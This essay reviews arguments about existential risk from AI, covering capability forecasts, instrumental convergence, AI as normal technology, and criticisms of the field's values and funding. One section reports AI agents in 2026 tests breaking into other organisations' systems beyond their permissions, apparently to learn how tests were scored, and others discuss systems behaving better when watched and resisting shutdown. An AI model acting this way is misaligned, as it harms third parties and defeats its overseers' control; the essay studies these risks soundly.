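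Sceptics often reply that growth follows an S-curve, which rises fast and then levels off. In the simplest S-curve, the growth rate is *r*(1 − *x*/*K*), where *x* is the present level, *K* is the ceiling and *r* is the growth rate at the start. When *x* is a tenth of *K*, the growth rate is only 10 per cent below *r*, a difference that is easy to miss in noisy data. The early part of the curve is therefore a poor guide to the ceiling. Theodore Modis, a leading sceptic, fitted such a curve to internet use in 2005 and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent of people. Fisher and Severini put the American figure at about 92 per cent and still rising.

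They conclude that people who expect a transformation carry a heavy burden of argument, though they allow that a cautious version of the view could meet it. Carlsmith's version is fairly cautious. He gives a 35 per cent chance that nobody will be able to build such systems by 2070, and his argument doesn't require progress to be exponential or to follow from any law of history. It also doesn't depend on whether a machine can be truly intelligent, as long as it can do the relevant tasks. Sceptics who say that progress will stop also carry a burden of argument, as Modis found.

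A forecast can depend as much on the choice of data as on the choice of curve. METR measures an AI system's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Reaching a working month of 167 hours would take log₂(167/12), or 3.8, doublings. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 88.6 days since 2024, but every 196.5 days since 2019. The horizon would reach a working month in about 337 days (early 2027) at the faster rate, or about 747 days (early 2028) at the slower one.

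The shorter window is better if a lasting change in how companies train AI systems sped up progress around 2024, and the longer one is better if the recent pace is temporary. Later estimates fall in between. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) both gave a doubling time of about four months, so the wait would be about 15 months. The estimates aren't strictly comparable, though, because the institute used tasks that a system completes 80 per cent of the time.

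In March 2026 METR also corrected an assumption in its analysis, which lowered its recent horizon estimates by up to 20 per cent. Starting from a horizon 20 per cent shorter would add about a month to the wait at the faster rate and two months at the slower one. A more serious problem is that METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. In May it could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. A working month is about ten times as long as that, so METR would need new tasks to tell whether the forecast had come true.

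The difference between 2027 and 2028 hardly matters for Carlsmith's argument, though it is important to a government deciding what to regulate next year. Even if the horizon doubled only once every five years, it would reach a month by about 2045. The inference from the measure to the premise is weaker, because a system that finishes half of a set of month-long tasks, mostly in software, may still be far from outperforming the best humans at military strategy or persuasion.

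### Promises that nobody can check

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) doubts the promise of artificial general intelligence (AI that could do any intellectual task a human can) because he thinks it is not clearly defined and has not been shown to be feasible. He distinguishes ordinary hype, which usually fades when a product disappoints, from *deep hype*, which consists of promises to transform civilisation at some vague future date. Nobody can check such promises now, so they can attract money and attention for much longer.

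Belsunces Gonçalves argues that venture capitalists, who fund young companies in the hope of enormous returns, play a large part in this. A vague promise suits them because many kinds of investor can read their own hopes into it, and a company that misses one target can announce another. A firm that promises a better kind of insulin cannot change targets so freely. He thinks this vagueness also influences governments, because leaders who believe a transformation is unavoidable may decide that regulation is out of date and let private companies direct the change.

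This is a plausible account of why people invest, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. In the 1840s, speculation in British railway shares ruined many investors but also paid for thousands of miles of track. Whether warnings of catastrophe help AI companies is a separate question, and answering it wouldn't show whether the warnings are true.

Hype may even make Carlsmith's premises more likely to be true. If exaggerated promises bring in vast sums, companies have stronger incentives to build the systems and more money to do it with. Fisher and Severini similarly argue that if enough powerful companies and states believe artificial general intelligence is inevitable, each will race to build it first, and that race may bring it about.

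Belsunces Gonçalves rightly faults many claims about AI because no date or event would count against them. Carlsmith's argument is less open to this criticism because he names a year and a threshold for damage. Nordmann would have us ask why we should accept a promised technology now. Companies that raise money by promising artificial general intelligence owe the public an answer, whatever their chances of building it.

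### Whether AI systems would want so much power

The premises about alignment and power-seeking rely on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different goals will find some of the same things useful, such as money or staying switched on. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that versions of this idea differ greatly in strength. The claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals is weaker than the claim that the agent will pursue power. The argument built on these premises needs the even stronger claim that many agents would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

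Thorstad uses himself as an example. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Hardly anyone wants to rule the world. An AI system could have slightly wrong goals, such as caring a little too much about whether people drink green tea, without being willing to sacrifice humanity for them.

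Supporters often point to experiments in which systems learned the wrong goal. In one, a system trained to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Thorstad replies that such systems were very simple. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent machine that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so it can run more trials. When Thorstad proposed this plan to GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

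He also criticises attempts to prove mathematically that AI systems will seek power. The best known are theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In a simplified case, an agent can shut down or end up in any of 99 other states, and cares only about where it ends up. If we shuffle its values at random among the 100 outcomes, shutting down is best only 1 per cent of the time. In that sense, "most" agents would resist being switched off.

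Thorstad asks us to add a region called Dreamland to an agent's environment. The agent can enter but never leave, and there it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 900 states, the same reasoning implies that nine agents in ten would end up there, so we could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. If that seems silly, we shouldn't trust the same reasoning about shutdown either. Developers also don't assign values at random. Thorstad would much rather help an old woman across the road than rob her, and being able to swap those two values on paper doesn't mean he was ever close to preferring robbery.

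His criticism of the theorems is convincing, but his reply to the experiments is less so. GPT-4o was answering a question about a plan, whereas the premise is about what a system does during a long task, when nobody asks whether its next step is acceptable. A system could answer such questions well and still act unacceptably, just as a person can explain why cheating is wrong and still cheat.

Carlsmith also has to show less than Thorstad demands. He says that *some* systems will seek power and that the effects will add up, which doesn't require any single system to aim to rule the world. If companies used 100 different systems, and each independently had a 0.5 per cent chance of seeking power on a large scale, there would be a 39 per cent chance that at least one did. The systems wouldn't be independent, since companies train them in similar ways, and a single power-seeking system might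 be easy to stop.

Thorstad concludes only that the leading arguments do not establish what they need to, and Carlsmith never claimed that they did. Given the premises about possibility and incentives, Carlsmith put the chance that alignment is very difficult and that serious power-seeking follows, both together, at 26 per cent. Someone persuaded by Thorstad might lower that figure to 5 per cent, which would reduce Carlsmith's overall estimate from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. That is a large change, but 1 per cent would still justify the £1 billion safety rule discussed earlier.

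### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly dispute the premise about disempowerment. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which changed almost everything, but over decades. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came around 40 years later, after owners had redesigned their buildings and reorganised their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to adopt AI at a similarly slow pace, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

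They also distinguish a system's capability from its power. A highly capable system can't do much harm if it has no access to money, weapons or other people's computers. People decide how much access to give, and they can use familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and giving each program only the permissions it needs. A system would have to do well in less important jobs before a company let it run anything important. One that misunderstood its instructions as badly as Russell's cancer machine would fail in those jobs long before anyone used it in a hospital.

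Narayanan and Kapoor's best point is that disempowerment requires a long series of human failures, with time between them for people to notice. One good reply is that a system may be able to tell when people are testing it, and behave better then than it does later. Rose Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023), which compares the claims it reviews with Carlsmith's premises, treats this ability as a separate precondition of the danger. If systems can do this, good performance in minor jobs is weaker evidence than Narayanan and Kapoor need.

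The other reply is that slow adoption by hospitals and factories won't protect anyone from the companies that build AI. These companies use the newest systems first, often in their own research, and don't have to redesign a factory to do so. A system could also obtain access that nobody decided to give it.

### What the incidents of 2026 add

In 2023 Hadshar found strong evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified goals, but no public example of a system seeking power against its makers' wishes. The record has since changed: in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without authorisation to go outside the test. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Also in July, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models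 had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

These incidents are direct evidence about alignment, because they show that capable agents sometimes exceed their permissions on other people's real computers when this helps them with a task. That counts against the hope that a system able to explain the rules will follow them. The break-in at Hugging Face also fits the weaker form of instrumental convergence, because the agents sought access they didn't have in order to do better on a test. Anthropic's case is harder to interpret, since some of the blame lies with the people who set up the tests.

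The evidence only partly supports the premise about power-seeking. Carlsmith had in mind systems in general use causing more than $1 trillion of damage, but this evidence comes from tests that caused no such damage. Seeking information about how a test is scored is also very different from seeking control over humanity, so Thorstad's strongest version of instrumental convergence has gained little support.

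There is no direct evidence that AI will permanently disempower humanity. Experiments can't supply it, because a loss of control that people later reverse wasn't permanent. Indirect evidence could come from how quickly people notice a problem and how well they deal with it, and so far that evidence is mixed. The agents got into another company's systems before anyone stopped them, but OpenAI then contained them and paused some of its training. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved a new model that didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect companies to correct themselves in this way, but these cases don't show that companies would do so with a more capable system.

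The same incident can therefore make one premise more likely and another less likely. Suppose incidents like these are twice as likely if alignment is very difficult as if it isn't. Carlsmith's probability for that premise would rise from 40 to 57 per cent, and his total from 5.1 to 7.3 per cent. But if the incidents also made companies and governments more careful, so that the chance of permanent disempowerment given serious power-seeking fell from 40 to 28 per cent, the total would go back to 5.1 per cent. Anyone who revises an estimate like Carlsmith's should publish the new figure for each premise, because the total could stay the same even when those figures had changed.

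## Criticisms of the field's values, funding and membership

The last of Carlsmith's six premises is that humanity's permanent loss of power would be an existential catastrophe. He gave this premise a probability of 95 per cent, an estimate that rests largely on a judgement about what makes a future good. Researchers on existential risk often make such judgements on behalf of all humanity, although the researchers are few and a handful of donors fund much of their work.

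Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised the field from inside in *Democratising Risk* (2021), when Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They think the study of human extinction was overdue, but argue that its usual methods aren't yet fit for purpose and might even make people less safe. They kept their main claims in a revised version, published as a book chapter (Cremer and Kemp, 2024).

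### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp use the name *techno-utopian approach* for the set of ideas on which they think Bostrom and others founded the field. It has three parts:

- *Transhumanism* is the view that it would be valuable to explore forms of life beyond the human, such as biologically enhanced people or digital minds.
- *Total utilitarianism* is the view that the best outcome is the one with the most well-being in total, so that adding a happy person is a gain just as making an existing person happier is.
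- *Strong longtermism*, as Greaves and MacAskill defend it, gives priority to the far future.

Someone who accepts all three will think that a civilisation with the most advanced technology possible could contain enormous value. They will regard failing to reach that state as an existential catastrophe, and preventing that failure as an overwhelming duty that might justify exceptional measures.

Cremer and Kemp describe this as a general type, much as an economist might describe capitalism, and don't claim that every researcher believes all of it. To show its influence, they point out that two of Bostrom's papers had 1,046 citations in total by May 2021, while one of the few papers to propose a different framework had 24. But Bostrom's papers were much older, and scholars also cite work they disagree with, so the count shows that most people in the field know his definitions but doesn't show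 that they share his ethics.

### A definition with a good future built in

In 2013 Bostrom defined four kinds of existential catastrophe in terms of *technological maturity*, a state in which people have about as much economic productivity and control over nature as is possible. Humanity might die out before reaching maturity, survive but never reach it, reach it in a badly flawed form, or reach it and then lose what it had gained.

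Suppose people live well and equally on Earth for the next billion years but make no major technological progress. Under Bostrom's definition, both this and extinction in a nuclear war are existential catastrophes. Cremer and Kemp say the definition treats the two as morally equivalent. This is an overstatement, because a doctor can call a broken leg and a heart attack emergencies without thinking them equally bad. But they are right that someone who doesn't care about maximal technology has little reason to accept the definition.

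Ord's definition of existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, doesn't mention technology. He suggests that people first bring existential risk down to a low level and then hold a "Long Reflection", an extended discussion of what future to aim for. Cremer and Kemp object that this order is backwards, because nobody can tell which risks threaten our potential without some idea of what that potential is. This is a minor problem for extinction, which nearly everyone wants to avoid, but it is more serious when researchers consider slowing down technology. A transhumanist might see a slowdown as a threat to our potential, while somebody else might see it as a way of protecting it.

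Cremer and Kemp also argue that few people share these values. In a survey they cite, 23.6 per cent of philosophers favoured consequentialism, and only some of those are total utilitarians. Only slightly more, about 26 per cent, favoured theories based on duties, so the survey mainly shows that philosophers disagree. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view may be true, but they object to relying on a single view when nobody knows which is right.

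Their remedy is to separate questions of value from questions of fact. In *extinction ethics*, philosophers would ask how bad human extinction would be and why, and in *existential ethics*, which kinds of society are good or bad. Other researchers would study how likely global catastrophes and extinction are. A volcanologist could then estimate the chance that an eruption kills a billion people without first deciding whether humanity should settle the galaxy.

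### Threats without the people they strike

Cremer and Kemp complain that most writers on existential risk simply list hazards. Researchers who study disasters divide risk into several parts. The *hazard* is the event, such as an eruption. *Exposure* is the people and things it could affect, and *vulnerability* is how badly it would harm them. Many researchers now add *response*, which includes any harm people do while dealing with the danger.

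Such a list can miss how much the danger from a hazard depends on other conditions. To take made-up numbers, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance this century of an eruption that ruins a tenth of the world's harvest. If countries have stored food and keep trading, the chance that the eruption leads to a famine that kills a billion people might be 1 in 1,000. If they are at war and have banned food exports, it might be 1 in 10. The total risk of such a famine is then 1 in 10,000 in the first case and 1 in 100 in the second, although the eruption is equally likely in both.

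Cremer and Kemp give the example of a plan to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. The spraying doesn't look like a global catastrophe in itself, but if a war stopped it for several years, the warming it had been masking would arrive very quickly. Someone who studied the spraying and the war separately would probably overlook this danger.

They therefore think it naive to ask whether climate change is an existential risk, and would instead ask how much it raises the overall chance of extinction, given the state of the world at the time. This question is better but much harder to answer, because six hazards can combine in 15 pairs and 20 groups of three, and nobody has reliable probabilities even for most single hazards. The approach therefore seems more useful for finding weak points, such as low food stocks, than for producing a better estimate than Ord's.

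Ord allows for some of this by discussing "risk factors", which make other risks worse. Cremer and Kemp reply that he gives priority to direct risks, and that researchers tend to call a risk direct when they can tell a seemingly complete story about how it would kill everyone. They think this favours speculative dangers such as AI over better-documented ones such as climate change, because it is hard to rule out a story about machines that don't yet exist.

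### Response risk

*Response risk* is the danger that people do harm by trying to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose a worldwide surveillance system would cut the chance that an engineered pandemic causes an existential catastrophe from 3 to 1 per cent, but had a 4 per cent chance of creating a permanent tyranny. An analyst who counted only pandemics would recommend the system, though it would raise the total existential risk by about two percentage points.

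Cremer and Kemp call the habit of seizing emergency powers in response to a threat the "Stomp Reflex", and they find examples in recent history. The United States passed the Patriot Act, which gave the state wide new powers, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Fear of nuclear attack had already led the country to keep far more secrets from its citizens and to give the president sole power to launch its nuclear weapons. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study which found that more people died in natural disasters where governments used more emergency powers, even after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster. The study can't easily rule out the reverse explanation, that governments claim more powers when they are already losing control.

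Cremer and Kemp's main example from the field is Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). Bostrom considered what could protect people if some future invention let small groups destroy civilisation. One possibility was for everyone to wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, so that officials could send police or drones at the first sign of trouble. Cremer and Kemp call this his preferred solution, which is unfair, because he was describing what might be necessary if such an invention appeared. But he published the idea in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications, and an aspiring autocrat could easily cite it without mentioning that condition.

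Cremer and Kemp also argue that the techno-utopian approach leaves people with only two options, both bad. If people develop every powerful technology, they may need mass surveillance to survive it. If they stop, they have suffered an existential catastrophe by the approach's own definition. Someone who drops that definition can consider giving up a few dangerous technologies and keeping the rest. Cremer and Kemp think this has worked before. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt its enemy's supplies, and a 1976 treaty banning such uses of the weather seems to have curtailed further research. Weather modification was fairly easy to give up, though, because nobody had found a way to win wars with it.

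Bans carry response risk too, since they might delay a vaccine or drive research into secret laboratories. Cremer and Kemp say the techno-utopian approach is especially prone to response risk, but say they won't compare it with the alternatives. They show that the risk is real and that the field had neglected it, but without that comparison nobody can tell whether their own proposals would be safer.

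### The reforms and how people received them

Cremer and Kemp propose four reforms. Researchers should analyse the risk of extinction separately from the ethics of extinction and of different societies. They should state their moral and factual assumptions openly and learn from advances in risk assessment in other fields, particularly climate science and disaster research. The field should also bring in people with a wider range of views and let ordinary citizens judge its recommendations.

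Cremer described the paper's reception in a forum post of December 2021, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (EA is effective altruism). The paper had gone through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, about half of whom she and Kemp had chosen because they expected them to disagree. She wrote that many reviewers were helpful, but that some, often senior scholars, tried to stop publication, mostly because they feared it would offend funders. She did not know whether this fear was justified. She also wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends and collaborators over the paper. She named nobody, so outsiders have only her account of these private events.

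The public replies were much friendlier. MacAskill said he was sorry about what they had been through and offered to help fund detailed criticism of longtermism. Others who made funding decisions, including the head of the grant-maker EA Funds, wrote that they would not hold such papers against anyone. A commenter at Open Philanthropy said that whoever had predicted people there would be angry had not spoken for the organization.

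Some readers agreed with much of what Cremer and Kemp proposed but not with their account of the field's problems. One wanted more scientific research, more varied funding and more public involvement, but thought that most recent work on longtermism didn't depend on techno-utopian assumptions. Another had worked on existential risk for five or six years, after working on patient safety and public health, and had never felt drawn to transhumanism or strong longtermism. He saw extinction as the extreme case of ordinary risk. Two commenters are a small sample, but they give some reason to doubt that one set of values dominates the field as much as Cremer and Kemp say.

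The most critical reply came from a commenter called Rubi, who agreed that funding should be more diverse but thought the paper poorly argued. Rubi wrote that it covered too many topics and often asserted that a case existed instead of making it. One example was its claim that it was unclear why *differential technological development* (speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones) should be easier than a ban. Cremer and Kemp replied that they had meant to list open questions, as in a research agenda, and that the policy had almost no peer-reviewed evidence behind it. They didn't need to answer every objection they raised, but they should have considered the obvious answer to this one, which is that a country can develop a vaccine on its own, whereas a ban on a dangerous technique needs other countries to cooperate.

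Another commenter objected to Cremer and Kemp's remark that people who value virtue, freedom or equality might not mind a long future without industry. The commenter suggested that nearly half of all children would die in such a future. This is a good reply, because people can want medicine without being transhumanists.

### A few funders

Cremer and Kemp report that by December 2021 Open Philanthropy had given more than $37 million to work on global catastrophic risks, $99 million to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $196 million to potential risks from AI. Not all of the AI money concerned existential risk. They add that the Future of Humanity Institute had received over $14 million from Open Philanthropy. Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, who both became rich from technology, had also supported research groups in the field. These sums don't show what share of the field's income came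 from each donor, but they show that a researcher whom Open Philanthropy turned down would have had few equally large alternatives.

A donor can influence research without threatening anyone, because researchers may avoid subjects they expect the donor to dislike. Nobody can count the papers that go unwritten as a result. A promise not to punish critics helps but can't fully remove the worry, since donors may sincerely mistake work they disagree with for bad work.

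Some evidence also counts against the charge. Cremer and Kemp wrote their criticism while working at two of the institutes it concerned, and Thorstad published much of his while working at a third. Institutes that silenced all criticism would not have employed them. But these critics already had posts, and their experience may be weak evidence of how somebody applying for a first grant would be treated.

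Whether more funders would help depends on how different they are. Suppose each funder has a 30 per cent chance of rejecting a good proposal because its staff dislike the conclusion. A researcher who applies to three funders with unrelated prejudices has only a 2.7 per cent chance of being rejected by all three for this reason. If the funders share the same prejudice, the chance is still 30 per cent. One commenter on Cremer's post warned that funders who agreed too closely would be no better than a single funder, and that funders who agreed too little would pay for work that others thought harmful. Another replied that having several funders, even like-minded ones, makes it less likely that one personal quarrel will leave somebody without funding.

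Cremer's post called for breaking up the big funding bodies, and a commenter reasonably asked who would do that, since most are private foundations. Researchers can more easily look for other kinds of income. Relying on a few donors is also risky even when they never interfere. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder's charitable fund had become a major supporter of longtermist projects that year, and the fund's staff resigned, warning that it would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants.

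### A narrow range of people

Cremer and Kemp note that most of the field is in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and that moral philosophers dominate its highest levels. They describe it as fairly uniform in class, nationality, religion and several other respects, but give no count of its members. They cite a 2007 survey in which 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were men, but the respondents were transhumanists, not researchers on existential risk. Better evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where many of the experts had links to effective altruism, though this may partly reflect how the organisers recruited them.

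A narrow membership would make the field's estimates worse if its members tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each person's error has a typical size *s*, and the errors of any two people have a correlation *c*. The typical error of an average of *n* people is then

*s* × √(*c* + (1 − *c*)/*n*)

If one person's typical error is *s*, averaging 100 people's estimates reduces it to 0.1*s* when their errors are unrelated, but only to 0.71*s* when the errors have a correlation of 0.5. In the second case, asking a million more people with the same background would hardly help. Disagreement within the field is therefore less reassuring than it looks if everybody shares the same assumptions.

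Cremer and Kemp cite a model by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a varied group of problem solvers beats a group of the best individual solvers. In that model, everyone agrees on how good each solution is. People who study the future often disagree about this, so the model is a better reason to ask a wider range of people how a disaster might happen than to ask them which futures are best. Variety also doesn't guarantee accuracy. In a 25-year study, Tetlock found that specialists beat other educated people at forecasting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons.

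People from other disciplines can also notice questions that the field ignores. In *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods*, an episode of the podcast The Good Robot, two critics think that writers on existential risk value human intelligence too far above other species, treat genocide as less important than extinction, and ignore history when they speculate about the future. The criticism about genocide applies to anyone who judges events mainly by their effect on the number of future people, but not to someone who wants to prevent extinction for the sake of people now alive.

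### The TESCREAL thesis

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, criticize the field's intellectual origins. In 2024 they grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism (an optimistic form of transhumanism from 1980s California), singularitarianism (the expectation that superhuman machines will soon transform everything), cosmism (the hope that people will merge with technology and spread through space), Rationalism (an online movement to improve reasoning), effective altruism and longtermism. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they argue that the ambition to build artificial general intelligence grew out of 20th-century Anglo-American eugenics, the attempt to improve the human stock by controlling who has children. They believe that racist and other discriminatory attitudes from that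 tradition are still widespread among people who build AI, and that these people use the language of safety to avoid accountability.

Historians support part of this ancestry. Bell and Taillandier's *Cosmos-politanism* connects the growth of transhumanist thought with Darwin and with the early 20th century, when biologists combined natural selection with genetics. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society in 1959.

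Transhumanists usually answer that individuals and families would choose enhancements for themselves, whereas eugenicists used state power. The difference is important because American states forcibly sterilised more than 60,000 people. *Creating a Higher Breed* nevertheless argues that transhumanists can't deny all substantive ties to eugenics. Free choices can also have a combined effect that nobody chose. If most rich parents bought more intelligence for their children, other parents would feel pressure to do the same, and those who couldn't afford it might see their children valued less.

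*Whose Safety?* (2026) applies the thesis to research on AI safety. It argues that the movements promise to liberate all of humanity but rely on an idea of the human that leaves out Black and other marginalised people. It also argues that fear of an apocalypse hasn't stopped their members from building advanced AI, and makes them want to build it first. A critic can test this second claim against what companies do, without relying on the history of the ideas.

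The seven movements also disagree with one another, and few people belong to all of them. Globaia, which publishes a simplified guide to Gebru and Torres's paper, notes that not everyone associated with the movements holds all the views, and that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these movements. The thesis is about what drives the race to build AI, so it is less relevant to researchers such as demographers who study the year 2200.

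### When an origin matters

An idea's origin doesn't make it false. Francis Galton, who invented the word "eugenics", also introduced the statistical idea of correlation. Anyone can check the mathematics of correlation, so Galton's opinions about human breeding don't affect it. Critics can likewise check the upper limit that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated for humanity's natural extinction rate by examining the fossils and the formula.

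The origins of a claim matter more when people have to rely on somebody's judgement. Suppose you think there is a 10 per cent chance that some danger is real, and then a panel of experts tells you it is. If they are four times as likely to say so when it is real as when it isn't, your credence should rise to about 31 per cent. If you then learn that they would have said so in either case, because of how they were chosen or what they already believed, your credence should return to 10 per cent rather than fall to zero, because their warning is no evidence either way.

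Ord's estimate of one in six and Carlsmith's of 5 per cent rest heavily on judgement, so readers have good reason to ask where their assumptions come from. The same is true of the intuition that a future without technological maturity would be a catastrophe. If that intuition comes from a tradition that ranked people by intelligence, it deserves less trust until someone supports it on other grounds.

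Gebru and Torres also make an argument that is independent of their claims about the history of eugenics. In their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, they say that engineers can test a system built for a specific use but can't adequately test the safety of one with no defined use.

### Whether distant dangers distract from present ones

Many critics think that talk about human extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already does, such as biased decisions and false information. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big Bang, Low Bar* quotes this passage in order to answer it. Some of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had similar worries. One said that superintelligence makes for vivid stories, but that a subject that is easy to talk about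 isn't necessarily the greatest risk.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June. One group read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks from AI, a second read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a fourth read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in subject but not in style.

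Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how great their impact would be. The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows the effect of the same headlines on ratings of *immediate* harms, compared with reading nothing. The figures in brackets are *p*-values, the chance of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests.

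| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (under 0.01), February | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood within ten years | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (0.37), May | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact if they happen | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (0.051), May | +0.11 (0.67) |

Only the fall in perceived impact in May fits the charge of distraction, and it did not recur in June. The unadjusted *p*-value for June, 0.45, implies a 95 per cent range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as May's. In June people also thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

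Hoes and Gilardi therefore give good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care noticeably less about present harms, at least straight away. They didn't test the effect of years of such headlines. Participants could also give every danger a ten, because they didn't have to choose between them. A parliament with time for only one bill on AI does have to choose, and so does a foundation deciding where to spend each dollar. Both could be distracted from present harms even if the public's worries never changed.

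To find out whether talk of extinction diverts attention and money from AI's other harms, researchers would have to estimate what legislators and donors would have done without it. Open Philanthropy's $196 million might have gone partly to research on biased software, or all of it might have gone to mosquito nets. Legislators don't always have to choose between the two subjects. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers both the software that employers use to select staff and the largest general-purpose models. But one law isn't enough to tell how much attention each subject would have received if nobody had talked about extinction.

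### Who may decide which futures count as catastrophes

Belsunces Gonçalves argues that investors who back projects on AI safety or space settlement present themselves as stewards of humanity's survival, and that this displaces democratic control. Being right about the dangers would not give these investors a mandate from the people whose lives they want to change. A foundation can spend its own money on preventing whatever it considers a catastrophe, but it needs further authority if it wants a government to restrict other people's research or accept a risk on their behalf.

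Governments have made some decisions about the distant future in a more accountable way. The US Environmental Protection Agency decided how much plutonium a waste site may release over 10,000 years. Scientists could estimate how much would escape, but they couldn't tell the agency how much was acceptable. The agency set its limits in published rules, under powers granted by elected legislators, and a court later struck down one of those rules.

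Cremer and Kemp would go further and put recommendations about existential risk to deliberative assemblies, in which a varied group of citizens hears evidence, discusses it and votes. Kemp, Xu and colleagues also suggest, in *Reply to Bhowmik et al*, giving such assemblies assessments of catastrophic climate risk.

Assemblies could be especially useful where the field's definitions are most contested. Almost everyone would count extinction as a catastrophe, so there is little need to ask about it. People are more likely to disagree about a billion comfortable years without new technology, a world under permanent surveillance, or one in which digital minds have replaced human beings. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to distinguish dangers that look bad on a wide range of values from those that look bad only on one view of humanity's potential, and an assembly could help them do this.

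Cremer and Kemp also expect citizens to restrain extreme measures, since voters are unlikely to accept a policy that might kill them. But in their own examples, elected senators passed the Patriot Act by 98 votes to 1, and a democracy gave one person control of its nuclear weapons. An assembly that met for months might resist panic better than frightened politicians did in 45 days, but nobody has tested one in such an emergency.

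Assemblies are less suitable for estimating probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the public's estimates of extinction risk depend heavily on how researchers word the question. Discussion might reduce this effect, but it would be safer to ask citizens which risks they would accept than how large the risks are. They would also need to hear from experts who disagree with one another, because whoever chooses the experts can influence the result.

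It is also unclear which public to ask. In an assembly of 100 people representing the world's population, India and China would have about 17 or 18 members each and Britain probably one. People not yet born would have none, though they might have the most to lose. An assembly could appoint some members to argue for them, but those members would have to guess what people in 2300 will want, just like the philosophers they were meant to supervise. They might reasonably prefer decisions that later generations can reverse.
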